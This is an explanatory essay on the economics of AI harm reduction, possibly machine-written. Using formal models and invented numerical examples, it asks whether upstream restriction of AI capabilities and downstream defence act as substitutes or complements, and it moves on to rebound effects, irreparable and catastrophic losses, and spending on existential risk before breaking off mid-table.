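# Preventing or Mitigating AI Harm: Economic Models of Restriction and Defence as Substitutes or Complements

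## Restriction, defence, and the meaning of substitutes and complements

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm when people misuse it, when it fails, or when people hand it decisions that it makes badly. Governments, companies and individuals can reduce that harm in two broad ways. *Upstream restriction* limits which AI capabilities developers build, who can use them, or what the systems will do. A developer might train a model to refuse requests for malicious code, or sell access only to vetted customers. *Downstream defence* leaves the capabilities and their spread unchanged and makes people, software and institutions harder to hurt, for instance by repairing software flaws before attackers find them.

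Restriction and defence both cost money, and restriction also prevents useful work that people would have done with the restricted systems. Economists have studied similar pairs for decades, such as dikes and food stores, or emission cuts and sea walls. They ask how a change in the price of one measure should change the amount of the other. If defence against AI-enabled attacks becomes cheaper, should society restrict AI less, or more? The answer depends on whether restriction and defence are substitutes or complements, terms that policy writers often use more loosely than economists do.

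### From a capability to its damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to its damage into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. A developer builds a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal text (development) and makes it available (diffusion). A criminal uses it to automate spear phishing (use). An employee of an arms manufacturer falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the company's systems (initial harm). The criminal then sells documents to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

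Restriction acts before the first two steps. The developer can make the model more likely to refuse such requests, release it in stages, or close the accounts of customers who break its terms. Everything later in the chain is downstream, and there Bernardi and colleagues distinguish avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, as when companies hide their staff's names and contact details or courts punish phishers. (Punishment follows the crime, but the prospect of it deters people beforehand.) Defence, in their narrow sense, lowers the chance that a message works, through staff training, warnings on suspect emails, and a rule that only a few employees may open the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the harm after a successful intrusion. The company could keep some false documents on its servers to mislead a buyer. Here, "downstream defence" covers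 all three.

Climate policy makes the same division under other names. *Inter-relationships between adaptation and mitigation* (Klein, Huq and colleagues, 2007), a chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, uses "mitigation" for cuts in greenhouse gases, the upstream measure, and "adaptation" for adjustments to the warming that happens anyway. Writers on AI tend to call any measure against a risk a mitigation, which can confuse readers who move between the two literatures.

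### Self-protection, self-insurance and market insurance

A second, older classification cuts across the first. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker sorted the ways a person can prepare for a possible loss. *Self-protection* is spending that lowers the probability of the loss. *Self-insurance* is spending that reduces its size if it happens. *Market insurance* is a contract under which someone else pays after the loss.

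Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply Ehrlich and Becker's three terms, which were meant for individuals, to whole countries. Their example is an island that floods every other year without dikes, one year in six with 6-foot dikes, and one year in eleven with 15-foot dikes. The dikes are self-protection because they make floods less frequent without making each one less severe. The islanders can also self-insure by storing food, which reduces the damage from each flood but not how often floods happen. To have 100 pounds of food in a flood year, they must put aside 20 pounds in each dry year with the 6-foot dikes, but only 10 pounds with the 15-foot dikes. A government that plans its dikes and food stores separately will overlook that saving and, on Ihori and McGuire's analysis, spend too little on dikes.

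*Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) classes computer security measures such as firewalls, access controls, phishing training and device monitoring as self-protection, and backups, disaster recovery and incident response as self-insurance. Market insurance differs from both because it moves the loss from the victim to the insurer and its other customers. Society as a whole is no better off unless the contract also changes how people behave. Ehrlich and Becker's results on that effect belong in the discussion of insurance.

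Restriction acts upstream in the causal chain and defence acts downstream. The 1972 terms "self-protection" and "self-insurance" instead describe whether a measure changes the probability of a loss or its size. A defence can therefore be self-protection. Patching software, for example, is downstream because it leaves the AI model and its users untouched, but it lowers the probability of a loss.

Whether a measure is self-insurance or self-protection also depends on which event counts as the loss. A rule that only three employees may open the weapon designs does not stop a criminal from entering the network. The rule is self-insurance if the loss is the intrusion, but self-protection if the loss is the theft of the designs. Bernardi and colleagues therefore advise first choosing a specific use, harm or impact, and then identifying the other steps in relation to it.

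### Expected harm as a product of three factors

The probability of a loss itself has two parts, because somebody has to attempt an attack and the attempt has to succeed. The research organisation RAND, in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), accordingly defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence: the probability of an attack, the probability that an attack does damage, and the expected damage when it does. For attacks that recur many times a year it is easier to count attempts. The expected loss if nobody does anything about it, written M, is then

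M = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × severity of a success

Suppose the phisher now locks companies' files and demands a ransom. To use invented numbers, an industry faces 800 such attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. Sixteen attacks then succeed each year, so M is $8 million a year. Halving any one of the three factors reduces the loss to $4 million.

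| Measure | Place in the chain | Factor it lowers | Term of 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer closes the accounts of known phishers | Upstream | Attempts | Self-protection |
| The developer trains the model to refuse to write deceptive emails | Upstream | Attempts, chance of success | Self-protection |
| Courts punish phishers | Downstream | Attempts | Self-protection |
| Companies patch software and train staff | Downstream | Chance of success | Self-protection |
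| Companies keep backups | Downstream | Severity | Self-insurance |
| An insurer pays the victim | Downstream | None | Market insurance |

Restriction can affect more than the first two factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how AI changes each factor of the risk, splitting attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker per year. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one of the models, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at larger scale. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the total risk, and no single factor accounted for the rise. AI brought in attackers, let them try more often, improved their odds and increased the damage, in proportions that varied with the kind of attack. If AI raises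 every factor, withholding it can lower every factor, provided the attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the simulated experts' estimates of the effect on the number and size of attacks were often lower than the human experts', so the study is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

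A known weakness of the product is that it invites the reader to change one factor and hold the others fixed, even though a thinking opponent's response may change them too. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to break down risk, but rejected their simple product for calculating terrorism risk, because choices that affect one factor feed back on the others. Feedback also occurs with floods, since better levees encourage people to build on the flood plain, and the next breach then destroys more. The examples below leave out such feedback.

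### Marginal cost and marginal benefit

Another unit of a measure is worth buying if its *marginal benefit*, the harm that unit avoids, exceeds its *marginal cost*, the amount that unit costs. Suppose, in the phishing illustration, that each unit of patching and training costs $1 million, and that y units divide the success rate by 1 + y. The first unit halves the rate and saves $4 million. The second reduces the rate to a third of its original level and saves another $1.33 million. The third would save only $0.67 million, which is less than it costs, so it is not worth buying.

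The same figures give a *marginal cost curve*, which plots the cost of each further unit of risk reduction against the amount already achieved. Companies pay an average of 25 cents per dollar of loss avoided over the first million dollars of avoided losses. The average rises to 75 cents over the second million and $1.50 over the third. The curve rises because sensible defenders use their cheapest and most effective measures first.

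Spending should rise until another dollar avoids only a dollar of harm, which is the point where marginal benefit equals marginal cost. If companies can buy fractions of a unit, they should stop at about 1.8 units here and accept a remaining loss of about $2.8 million a year, because reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

Economists of computer security apply this reasoning to a single firm. In Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's model, summarised in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a firm spends on security until the expected marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Gordon and Loeb also proved, for two broad classes of formula linking spending to the chance of a breach, that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, and in the illustration it is 23%.

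With two measures, the rule applies to each, so the last dollar spent on restriction and the last dollar spent on defence must each avoid a dollar of harm. Otherwise, moving money from one to the other would reduce the total cost. The cost of restriction must include the benefits that legitimate users lose. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing a model's knowledge of virology, which may hinder a bioterrorist but will also hinder students and scientists who work on disease.

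### Two meanings of "complement"

In everyday use, two measures complement each other if a good plan contains both. Bernardi and colleagues use the word this way when, in arguing for more adaptation, they call it "a crucial complement" to measures that change AI capabilities. In economics, restriction and defence are *complements* if a fall in the price of defence raises the optimal amount of restriction, and *substitutes* if it lowers that amount.

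A plan can contain both measures while they are substitutes. Let x be the amount of restriction and r its price, and y the amount of defence and d its price. Keep M at $8 million, and let x units of restriction divide the number of attempts by 1 + x, just as y units of defence divide the success rate by 1 + y. Society then wants the smallest total of remaining loss and spending:

M / [(1 + x)(1 + y)] + rx + dy

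With restriction at $1 million a unit throughout, the best plans are these (again an illustration, with rounded figures):

| Price of defence, d | Optimal restriction, x | Optimal defence, y | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | $2.0 million |
| $0.5 million | 0.6 | 2.2 | $1.6 million |

Both plans use both measures. At the higher price of defence, society's total cost would be about $4.7 million with defence alone, against $4 million with the mixture. But when defence becomes cheaper, restriction falls by about two fifths, because better-defended companies are fooled by fewer of the messages that reach them, so stopping a message from being sent is worth less.

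Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, found the same confusion in climate policy. People who called emission cuts and adaptation complementary might mean that the best policy usually includes both, or that worse expected damage calls for more of both. Simple economic analysis supports both claims. The second also holds in the phishing example, where doubling the number of attempts at the original prices raises optimal restriction and optimal defence from 1.0 to about 1.5 units each. Neither claim determines what happens when one measure becomes cheaper. Across a range of models, Ingham and colleagues found that emission cuts and adaptation are generally substitutes.

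Even the everyday claim depends on what the planner is trying to reduce. Chong studies a firm that judges its plans by Value-at-Risk, a measure that leaves out any loss less likely than a chosen cut-off. Such a firm does best with self-protection alone, self-insurance alone, or neither. Once self-protection has pushed the probability of the loss below the cut-off, the loss no longer counts, so the firm has no reason to pay to make it smaller. A planner who minimises expected loss plus spending, as in the table above, has no such cut-off.

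Whether restriction and defence are substitutes or complements depends on the *cross effect*, the change that one more unit of restriction makes to the return on one more unit of defence. In the example, the first unit of defence saves $4 million if there is no restriction, but $2 million once restriction has halved the attempts. The cross effect is negative, so the measures are substitutes. Klein and colleagues define "synergy" as a combined effect greater than the sum of the separate ones, which is close to the definition of complements. The example does not meet this definition, because one unit of either measure alone would save $4 million, but one unit of each together saves $6 million, less than the $8 million sum.

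A positive cross effect must come from something other than this multiplication. Ingham and colleagues found that mitigation and adaptation can be complements in one special case, where the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation. Chong describes how costs can interact in a firm's computer security. Prevention and recovery raise each other's costs when they compete for the same staff and budget, have no effect on each other's costs when they come from separate vendors, and both become cheaper when an upgrade provides shared information and set-up work. If restriction similarly lowered the cost of defence, it would counteract the negative effect in the example, but the two measures would become complements only if the saving outweighed the reduction in the loss that defence has left to prevent.

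## How cheaper defence changes the optimal level of restriction

A little calculus shows when a saving in cost is large enough to turn two substitutes into complements. Let H(x, y) be the expected harm that remains after society has bought x units of restriction and y units of defence. Society wants the smallest possible total of harm and spending:

H(x, y) + rx + dy

As before, the price r includes the value of the useful work that restriction prevents. Here, defence becomes cheaper when the same protection costs less or the same money buys more protection.

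### The cross-derivative condition

Write H_x for the rate at which harm changes as restriction increases, and H_y for the rate at which it changes as defence increases. Both are negative, because both measures reduce harm. At the best plan the last unit of each measure avoids exactly as much harm as it costs:

−H_x = r and −H_y = d

If d falls a little, the last unit of defence avoids more harm than it costs, so society should buy more defence. Whether it should also change the amount of restriction depends on how the extra defence affects −H_x, the harm that another unit of restriction would avoid. The *cross derivative* H_xy, the rate at which H_x changes as y rises, measures this effect. If H_xy is positive, extra defence brings H_x closer to zero, so restriction avoids less harm than before at the same price, and society should buy less of it. If H_xy is negative, society should buy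 more restriction.

(H_xy is the cross effect defined earlier with its sign reversed, because H counts harm and the cross effect counts harm avoided. Substitutes have a negative cross effect and a positive H_xy.)

The adjustment goes through several rounds. Less restriction leaves more harm for defence to avoid, which justifies still more defence, which lowers the value of restriction again. Differentiating the two conditions with respect to d and solving them together gives the sum of all the rounds:

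change in x per unit rise in d = H_xy / (H_xx H_yy − H_xy²)

change in y per unit rise in d = −H_xx / (H_xx H_yy − H_xy²)

H_xx and H_yy measure how fast the returns to each measure diminish. The denominator is positive at any ordinary minimum, so the sign of H_xy determines whether x rises or falls with d. The fraction in the first line also gives the effect of r on y, so if cheaper defence lowers the optimal level of restriction, cheaper restriction lowers the optimal level of defence at the same rate.

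If restriction lowers only the probability of a loss, p(x), and defence lowers only its size, L(y), expected harm is p(x)L(y). Its cross derivative, p′(x)L′(y), is the product of two negative slopes, so it is positive, and the two measures are substitutes whatever the exact shape of the curves. Climate economists also start from substitution. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI growth and investment in renewable energy, describes it as the benchmark view, in which cheaper adaptation lowers the marginal benefit of cutting emissions. In an early paper, *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, Kane and Shogren (2000) used the theory of endogenous risk, meaning risk that people can change by their own actions, to look for the best mixture of adaptation and emissions cuts.

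The multiplication is an assumption, and it can fail in two ways that matter for AI. First, the two measures may act on different harms, in which case H_xy is zero. Email filters reduce losses from phishing but not from biological weapons, so their price should not affect how far developers restrict a model's knowledge of virology. Cheaper defence supports looser restriction only of the capabilities it protects against.

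Second, restriction may make attacks cruder but no less frequent. Suppose phishers send 100 messages, each of which does one unit of harm if it gets through. An AI model has polished 50 of them so well that no filter catches them, while the other 50 are clumsy and filters catch them all. If restriction removes the 50 polished messages, filters stop 50 messages with or without it, and the cross effect is zero. But if the phishers replace the polished messages with 50 more clumsy ones, filters stop 50 messages without restriction and all 100 with it. Restriction alone then does not reduce harm, filters alone halve it, and the two together eliminate it. H_xy is negative, so the measures are complements. It is therefore worth asking whether a proposed restriction will stop attackers or only leave them with worse tools.

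### A worked example

The phishing illustration used a form of H in which each measure divides the loss:

H(x, y) = M / [(1 + x)(1 + y)]

The two conditions for the best plan become

M / [(1 + x)²(1 + y)] = r

M / [(1 + x)(1 + y)²] = d

Dividing the first by the second gives (1 + y)/(1 + x) = r/d. Substituting this back into the first equation gives the solution:

1 + x = (Md/r²)^(1/3)

1 + y = (Mr/d²)^(1/3)

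The price of defence is in the numerator of the first formula, so cheaper defence means less restriction. The cube root makes the response gradual. When d falls to an eighth of its old value, 1 + x halves and 1 + y quadruples. Multiplying the two formulas together shows that the remaining harm is (Mrd)^(1/3), which falls whenever either measure gets cheaper. (The formulas apply as long as neither x nor y comes out negative.)

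The table gives four cases with r = 1 throughout. The numbers are invented and the unit of money is arbitrary.

| Loss if nothing is done, M | Price of defence, d | Restriction, x | Defence, y | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 1/8 | 4 | 39 | 5 | 13.875 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0 | 999 | 1 | 1.999 |
| 8,000 | 1/8 | 9 | 79 | 10 | 28.875 |

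When the price of defence falls from 1 to 1/8, the optimal level of restriction drops by more than half, and the remaining harm still halves, to 5. A society that overlooked the link between the price of defence and the best level of restriction might keep restriction at 9 and only add defence. It would then do best to set y at about 27, which would lower the remaining harm to about 3.5. But its total cost would be about 15.9, some 15% more than necessary, because part of its restriction would no longer avoid enough harm to justify the price. Kane and Shogren make the general point for climate policy, arguing that a better understanding of such links could reduce risk more at lower cost.

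The optimal level of restriction falls as defence gets cheaper, but it reaches zero only when defence costs a thousandth of its original price.

In the last row, the potential loss M has grown eightfold and defence has become eight times cheaper, so restriction is back at 9, because x depends only on the product Md in this example. Advances in AI could plausibly raise M by giving attackers more capable tools, and lower d by making it cheaper to find and repair flaws. Restriction should loosen if d falls by a larger factor than M grows, so a forecast of falling defence costs is not enough on its own to determine whether it should.

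The size of the response depends heavily on the form of H. Suppose that each unit of either measure halves the remaining loss, so that H = M/2^(x+y). A unit of restriction then always reduces loss as much as a unit of defence, so society should buy only the cheaper one. With M at 1,000 and r at 1, a fall in d from 1.01 to 0.99 would move the best plan from about nine units of restriction and no defence to no restriction and about nine units of defence. Real responses presumably fall between a gradual shift and this sudden switch, depending on how soon each measure runs out of cheap and effective options. Cheaper defence lowers the optimal level of restriction in both cases, so the direction of the effect is safer to rely on than its size.

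### When restriction and defence affect each other's costs

So far a unit of restriction has cost r regardless of how much defence society buys. Chong replaces the two separate bills with a joint cost c(x, y), whose own cross derivative, c_xy, is the amount that one more unit of either measure adds to the marginal cost of the other. The test for substitutes or complements then uses the sum

H_xy + c_xy

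If the sum is positive, the measures are substitutes. If it is negative, they are complements.

In the firm that Chong describes, c_xy is positive if prevention and recovery need the same limited staff, because hours spent on firewalls are not available for testing backups. It is zero if separate vendors supply the two, and negative if they share information and set-up work, such as an inventory of the company's devices. Flood protection has the same three possibilities. Flood barriers and waterproof interiors can draw on the same limited renovation budget and contractors, come through separate channels, or share the design and engineering of one large retrofit.

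Competition for staff can make the response to a price change much stronger. If, in the earlier example with M = 1,000 and r = d = 1, each unit of defence adds 0.1 to the price of a unit of restriction and vice versa, both measures start at about 7.3 units instead of 9. When the basic price of defence falls to 1/8, restriction drops to about 0.6, compared with 4 without the competition for staff. This is because society buys about 57 units of defence at the new price, which leaves very few staff available for restriction.

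The saving has to be large for the two measures to be complements. Chong measures x as the reduction in the probability of a loss and y as the reduction in its size, with the full loss set at 1. H_xy is then exactly 1 for a planner who minimises expected loss, so the measures are complements only if c_xy is below −1. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes needs a bigger saving still. One of Chong's numerical examples sets c_xy at −2.5, which makes the measures complements for a planner who minimises expected loss, but both are so expensive that this planner would buy neither.

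Restriction and defence can be complements in practice when they share a set-up cost. Suppose, again for illustration, that phishing costs an industry $10 million a year, and that a common database of phishing campaigns would cost $4 million a year to run. AI developers could use the database to find and close the phishers' accounts, which would cost another $1 million and cut losses by 40%. Companies could use it to filter their mail, which would cost a further d and halve losses. Both measures together would reduce the loss to $3 million. The table shows the sum of the loss and the spending for each plan, in millions of dollars.

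| Plan | Total cost if filtering costs 3 | Total cost if filtering costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Close accounts only | 11 | 11 |
| Filter mail only | 12 | 10 |
| Both | 11 | 9 |

When filtering is expensive, the industry does best to do nothing. At the lower price, it should both filter and close accounts, so cheaper defence raises restriction from zero. Filtering reduces the value of closing accounts from $4 million to $2 million, but it reduces the cost further, from $5 million to $1 million, because the industry would already be paying for the database in order to filter.

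Chong's examples concern one firm with one budget, whereas a developer usually pays to restrict an AI model and thousands of other organisations pay to defend themselves, which is closest to the case of separate vendors. The costs of restriction and defence would interact where both sides recruit from the same small pool of security specialists, or where one government agency funds both. They would also interact where a developer's records of abuse help defenders, or defenders' reports help the developer. This last possibility resembles the special case in which Ingham and colleagues found that climate mitigation and adaptation were complements, where the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation.

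A defence can also add to the hazard that restriction addresses. *Power Couple?* gives the example of climate adaptation that relies on AI, which requires a great deal of computing. In its model, the relation between adaptation and mitigation depends on how governments and companies manage that AI's energy use. If the electricity comes from fossil fuels, more adaptation means more emissions to cut. A security tool that can be misused could have a similar effect, because each extra copy protects its owner but also adds to the risk that restriction addresses.

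### When society chooses how widely to spread a capability

The price r is largely the value of the uses that restriction prevents, so we can restate the problem as a direct choice of how much use to allow. Let q be the number of uses of an AI capability and h the expected harm per use, given the defences in place. Society should permit every use worth more than h to the user, and no others. If better defence lowers h, society should permit more uses.

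Bernardi and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they argue that adaptation would let society enjoy more of the benefits of capabilities with both helpful and harmful uses. They extend it to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and argue that without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from these models is to restrict openness. But they define adaptation as reducing harm at a given level of diffusion. If diffusion then increases, as they hope it will, total harm can rise or fall.

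A simple formula shows which way. Let the best amount of use be

q = k × h^(−e)

where k is a constant and e is the elasticity of use, so that a 1% fall in harm per use raises use by about e%. Total harm, h times q, is then k × h^(1−e). If e is below 1, total harm falls when h falls. If e is above 1, total harm rises. Suppose use starts at 100 with a harm of 1 per use, and defence then halves the harm per use:

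| Elasticity, e | Uses after the change | Total harm (100 before) | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 59 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 69 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 100 |

Welfare, the value of all uses minus all harm, rises in every row. With e = 2, the original 100 uses do 50 less harm. The 300 new uses do 150 units of harm but are worth 200 to their users. Total harm doubles, but society is better off by 100. Society would have gained from the reduction in harm even if it had kept use at 100, so it would choose more use only if that raised welfare further.

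In the cube-root example, e = 0.5 and restriction lets through 1/(1 + x) of attempts. When defence becomes eight times cheaper, the harm that would occur without restriction falls from 100 to 25, but the share of attempts let through doubles from a tenth to a fifth, so actual harm halves from 10 to 5. A different assumption about how quickly the benefits of use run out would have made actual harm grow.

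The *rebound effect*, which energy economists have measured, is a close parallel. People who buy a more fuel-efficient car drive more, which offsets part of the fuel saving. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014) give the example of an air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year but leads its owner to use an extra 1, a rebound of 10%. If the elasticity of demand with respect to running cost is −0.5, extra use cancels half of the expected saving. If demand is more elastic than −1, the result would be "backfire", where efficiency raises total energy use, as the economist William Stanley Jevons suggested in 1865. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire in existing research, although they call the effect of efficiency on later innovation a "wild card".

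They also warn against attributing every rise in energy use after an efficiency gain to rebound, since economic growth raises use as well. Likewise, if total harm from AI grows while defences improve, the cause may be growth in AI use that would have happened anyway.

For AI, e could be low because harm is only part of what each use costs society, along with computing and staff time. If harm makes up a quarter of the full cost, a 1% fall in harm per use lowers the full cost by only 0.25%. Even with an elasticity of 2 with respect to full cost, use then rises by just 0.5%, so total harm falls. But e could be high for the release of a model's weights, because that decision is close to all or nothing, whereas households adjust their driving by a few miles. A small fall in expected harm could tip the decision and multiply use many times. The energy studies are therefore weak evidence about open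 release, and better evidence about gradual changes such as looser limits on an existing service.

The gain in welfare depends on who chooses how much to use. Gillingham and colleagues point out that rebound lowers welfare only if the costs to other people outweigh the private gains. Suppose each of 100 uses does 0.5 units of harm to the user and 0.5 to bystanders. Users choose how much to use and ignore the harm to bystanders, and their use has an elasticity of 2 with respect to their own harm per use. A defence that protects only users halves their harm per use, so use rises to 400. Users gain 50 units, but harm to bystanders rises from 50 to 200, leaving society worse off by 100.

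*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophical paper, gives a starker example. A climber asks for chalk to improve her grip, climbs higher with it, and eventually falls from a more dangerous height. The paper suggests that, as AI systems grow more powerful, a safety measure may similarly postpone the first failure until the system can do more damage. The argument assumes that the system will fail at some point, that the measure will delay the first failure until the system is more powerful, and that failures at higher levels of power are worse. It also assumes that the person with the chalk has no control over how high she climbs. If society can limit how far a capability spreads and counts all of the harm, better defence cannot make it worse off. If it can do neither, better defence could leave it worse off, as the chalk does the climber.

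Exposure can grow even if the AI system and its availability stay the same. Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Private investment and government protection*, studied levees and other flood protection after Hurricane Katrina. If private investors prefer better-protected areas, protection attracts capital, and the marginal value of protection rises because there is more to protect. Companies that trust their security might likewise hand more of their operations to software. A planner who adds defence only while the next unit is worth its cost can then stop too early, because a large investment may pay for itself where a small one does not. The paper's definition of protection also includes prohibiting projects that raise the risk, such as draining swamps, so a planner who expects a levee to attract building has reason to consider limiting that building at the same time.

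### Time, reacting attackers and losses beyond repair

All these calculations compare one settled state with another. In the cube-root example, restriction should fall to 4 once society has 39 units of defence in place. If society cuts restriction as soon as the price drops, with defence still at 9, harm doubles from 10 to 20. *Power Couple?* reports a similar result from climate models that include adaptation, where the timing of adaptation affects how much mitigation is best.

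The calculations also assume that attackers' behaviour changes only through the effects of x and y. A phisher who fails against a well-defended company may turn to a weaker one, so the harm avoided at the first company may overstate the harm society avoids.

In the cube-root form, enough defence can also bring any loss as close to zero as society likes. But some losses can't be repaired. Backups can restore a hospital's files, for example, but not a patient who died while the files were locked. When part of a loss is irreparable, restriction keeps some of its value even if defence costs nothing.

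## Catastrophic and irreversible losses

A small irreparable loss can justify a good deal of restriction. Suppose that, of the 1,000 units of expected loss in the earlier example, defence can do nothing about 16, while restriction still reduces all 1,000. The remaining harm is then

H(x, y) = 984 / [(1 + x)(1 + y)] + 16 / (1 + x)

If defence were free, society would buy so much of it that the first term vanished. It would then choose restriction x to minimise 16/(1 + x) + rx. With r = 1, the minimum is where (1 + x)² = 16, so x = 3. At any positive price of defence, some of the first term remains. This makes restriction worth more, so x never falls below 3.

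| Price of defence, d | Best x if defence can reduce the whole loss | Best x if it cannot reduce 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 1/1,000 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |

Restriction and defence are still substitutes here, but an irreducible 1.6% of the loss is enough to preserve a third of the original restriction. The minimum restriction is √(M₀/r) − 1, where M₀ is the irreducible loss and r is the price of restriction. This minimum falls as r rises, reaching 1 at r = 4 and zero at r = 16.

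The irreducible loss also limits how far better defence can make up for a growing threat. In the baseline example, an eightfold rise in M and an eightfold fall in d left restriction at 9. If the irreducible loss also grows eightfold, to 128, restriction should not go below about 10.3, whatever happens to the price of defence.

A loss can be huge and still mostly repairable. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reserve "existential" for three outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They argue that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically lead to any of these, because people live in many places and can adapt. The irreducible loss also depends on existing defences, so a new vaccine could shrink it.

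### When one success is enough

The baseline formula adds up losses, so sixteen successful attacks do sixteen times the damage of one. It does not fit harms that can happen only once, such as human extinction, or harms that add little when repeated, such as the theft of a secret that an earlier thief has already published. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) therefore treats existential catastrophe as something society cannot tolerate even once, and models it as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a steady average rate.

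If there are N attempts and each succeeds with a small chance q, the probability of at least one success is

1 − exp(−Nq)

where Nq is the expected number of successes. Let restriction lower N and defence lower q. Differentiating the probability once with respect to N and once with respect to q gives

exp(−Nq) × (1 − Nq)

Each measure reduces its own factor, so the two minus signs cancel and H_xy has the same sign as 1 − Nq. Restriction and defence are therefore complements when the expected number of successes, Nq, is above one and substitutes when it is below one.

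| | Nq = 5 | Nq = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe at the start | 99.3% | 39.3% |
| After halving N or q | 91.8% | 22.1% |
| After halving both | 71.3% | 11.8% |
| Gain from halving one, in percentage points | 7.5 | 17.2 |
| Gain from halving both, in percentage points | 28.0 | 27.6 |

With five expected successes, halving one factor still leaves 2.5, so catastrophe remains very likely and the effort achieves little. Halving the other factor as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by a further 20 percentage points. With 0.5 expected successes, the first halving provides most of the reduction, and the second lowers the probability by only about 10 points.

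Prices can turn this into a sudden jump. For example, suppose a catastrophe costs 6, r = 1, and the expected number of successes is 5/[(1 + x)(1 + y)].

| Price of defence, d | Restriction, x | Defence, y | Probability of catastrophe | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 5.96 |
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 46% | 5.29 |
| 1/8 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 27% | 3.31 |

When defence is at its highest price, enough protection to make a real difference costs more than it is worth, so society does best to buy none. When that price halves, society should buy both defence and restriction, which raises restriction from zero. When defence becomes cheaper still, restriction falls again because the expected number of successes is now below one. A planner who tests only small changes could miss the jump from buying nothing to buying both, because the first unit of either measure seems a waste of money.

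The expected number of successes also depends on the period the planner considers. At a steady rate of 0.05 successes a year, society expects half a success in ten years and five in a century. The two measures are therefore substitutes over a decade but complements over a century. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* uses the average time until catastrophe as a measure of risk. Here that time is 20 years. Halving one factor extends it to 40 years and halving both extends it to 80, so by this measure the two are complements whatever the annual rate. Discounting the future makes them more likely to be substitutes. If each year of survival has the same value and the measures are permanent, they are complements only when the annual rate of catastrophe exceeds the discount rate.

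All of this assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If every attacker relies on the same software flaw, their attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and reducing the number of attackers helps less than the formula implies.

### Planners who judge by the worst cases

So far the planner has minimised expected loss plus spending. Banks and insurers often judge risk by its worst outcomes instead. *Value-at-Risk* at 95% confidence is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. *Tail Value-at-Risk* at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If a firm has a 2% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing, its Value-at-Risk at 95% is zero. Its Tail Value-at-Risk is $400,000, because the loss occurs in two fifths of the worst 5% of cases.

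The firm in Chong's model buys at most one of self-protection and self-insurance if it measures risk by Value-at-Risk, even when buying one makes the other cheaper. If it uses Tail Value-at-Risk, the best plan can include both. When the probability p of a loss of size L is below the cut-off probability, Tail Value-at-Risk equals pL divided by the cut-off, so it depends on both the probability and the size of the loss, as expected loss does.

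In one of Chong's examples, a firm faces a 30% probability of a loss and can reduce that probability to as little as 5%. At a 70% confidence level, a firm using Value-at-Risk does nothing, while one using Tail Value-at-Risk lowers the probability to 24% and the size of the loss by about 2%. At 90%, the Value-at-Risk firm lowers the probability to 10% but does not change the size of the loss. At 99%, both firms leave the probability at 30% and reduce the size of the loss by 7%.

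The last result is odd for a risk measure meant to emphasise disasters. At 99% confidence, the firm considers only the worst 1% of cases. It cannot bring the probability of the loss below 5%, so the loss occurs in all of those cases whatever the firm does, and only its size matters. If the loss is a catastrophe whose size nobody can reduce, the firm would buy neither safeguard, although lowering the probability from 30% to 5% might be well worth the money. Expected loss is a better guide here because it falls whenever the probability of an irreparable event falls.

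### How much to spend on existential risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies expected-value reasoning to human extinction. A representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. After some years, AI either kills everyone or does not, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. With s for spending (Jones uses x, which here means restriction), the probability of extinction is

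δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−ks)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and k is the effectiveness of spending.

The argument for a large sum starts from the value that American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones then allows for the possibility that spending removes little of the risk, and runs 10 million simulations with inputs drawn evenly from these ranges:

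| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
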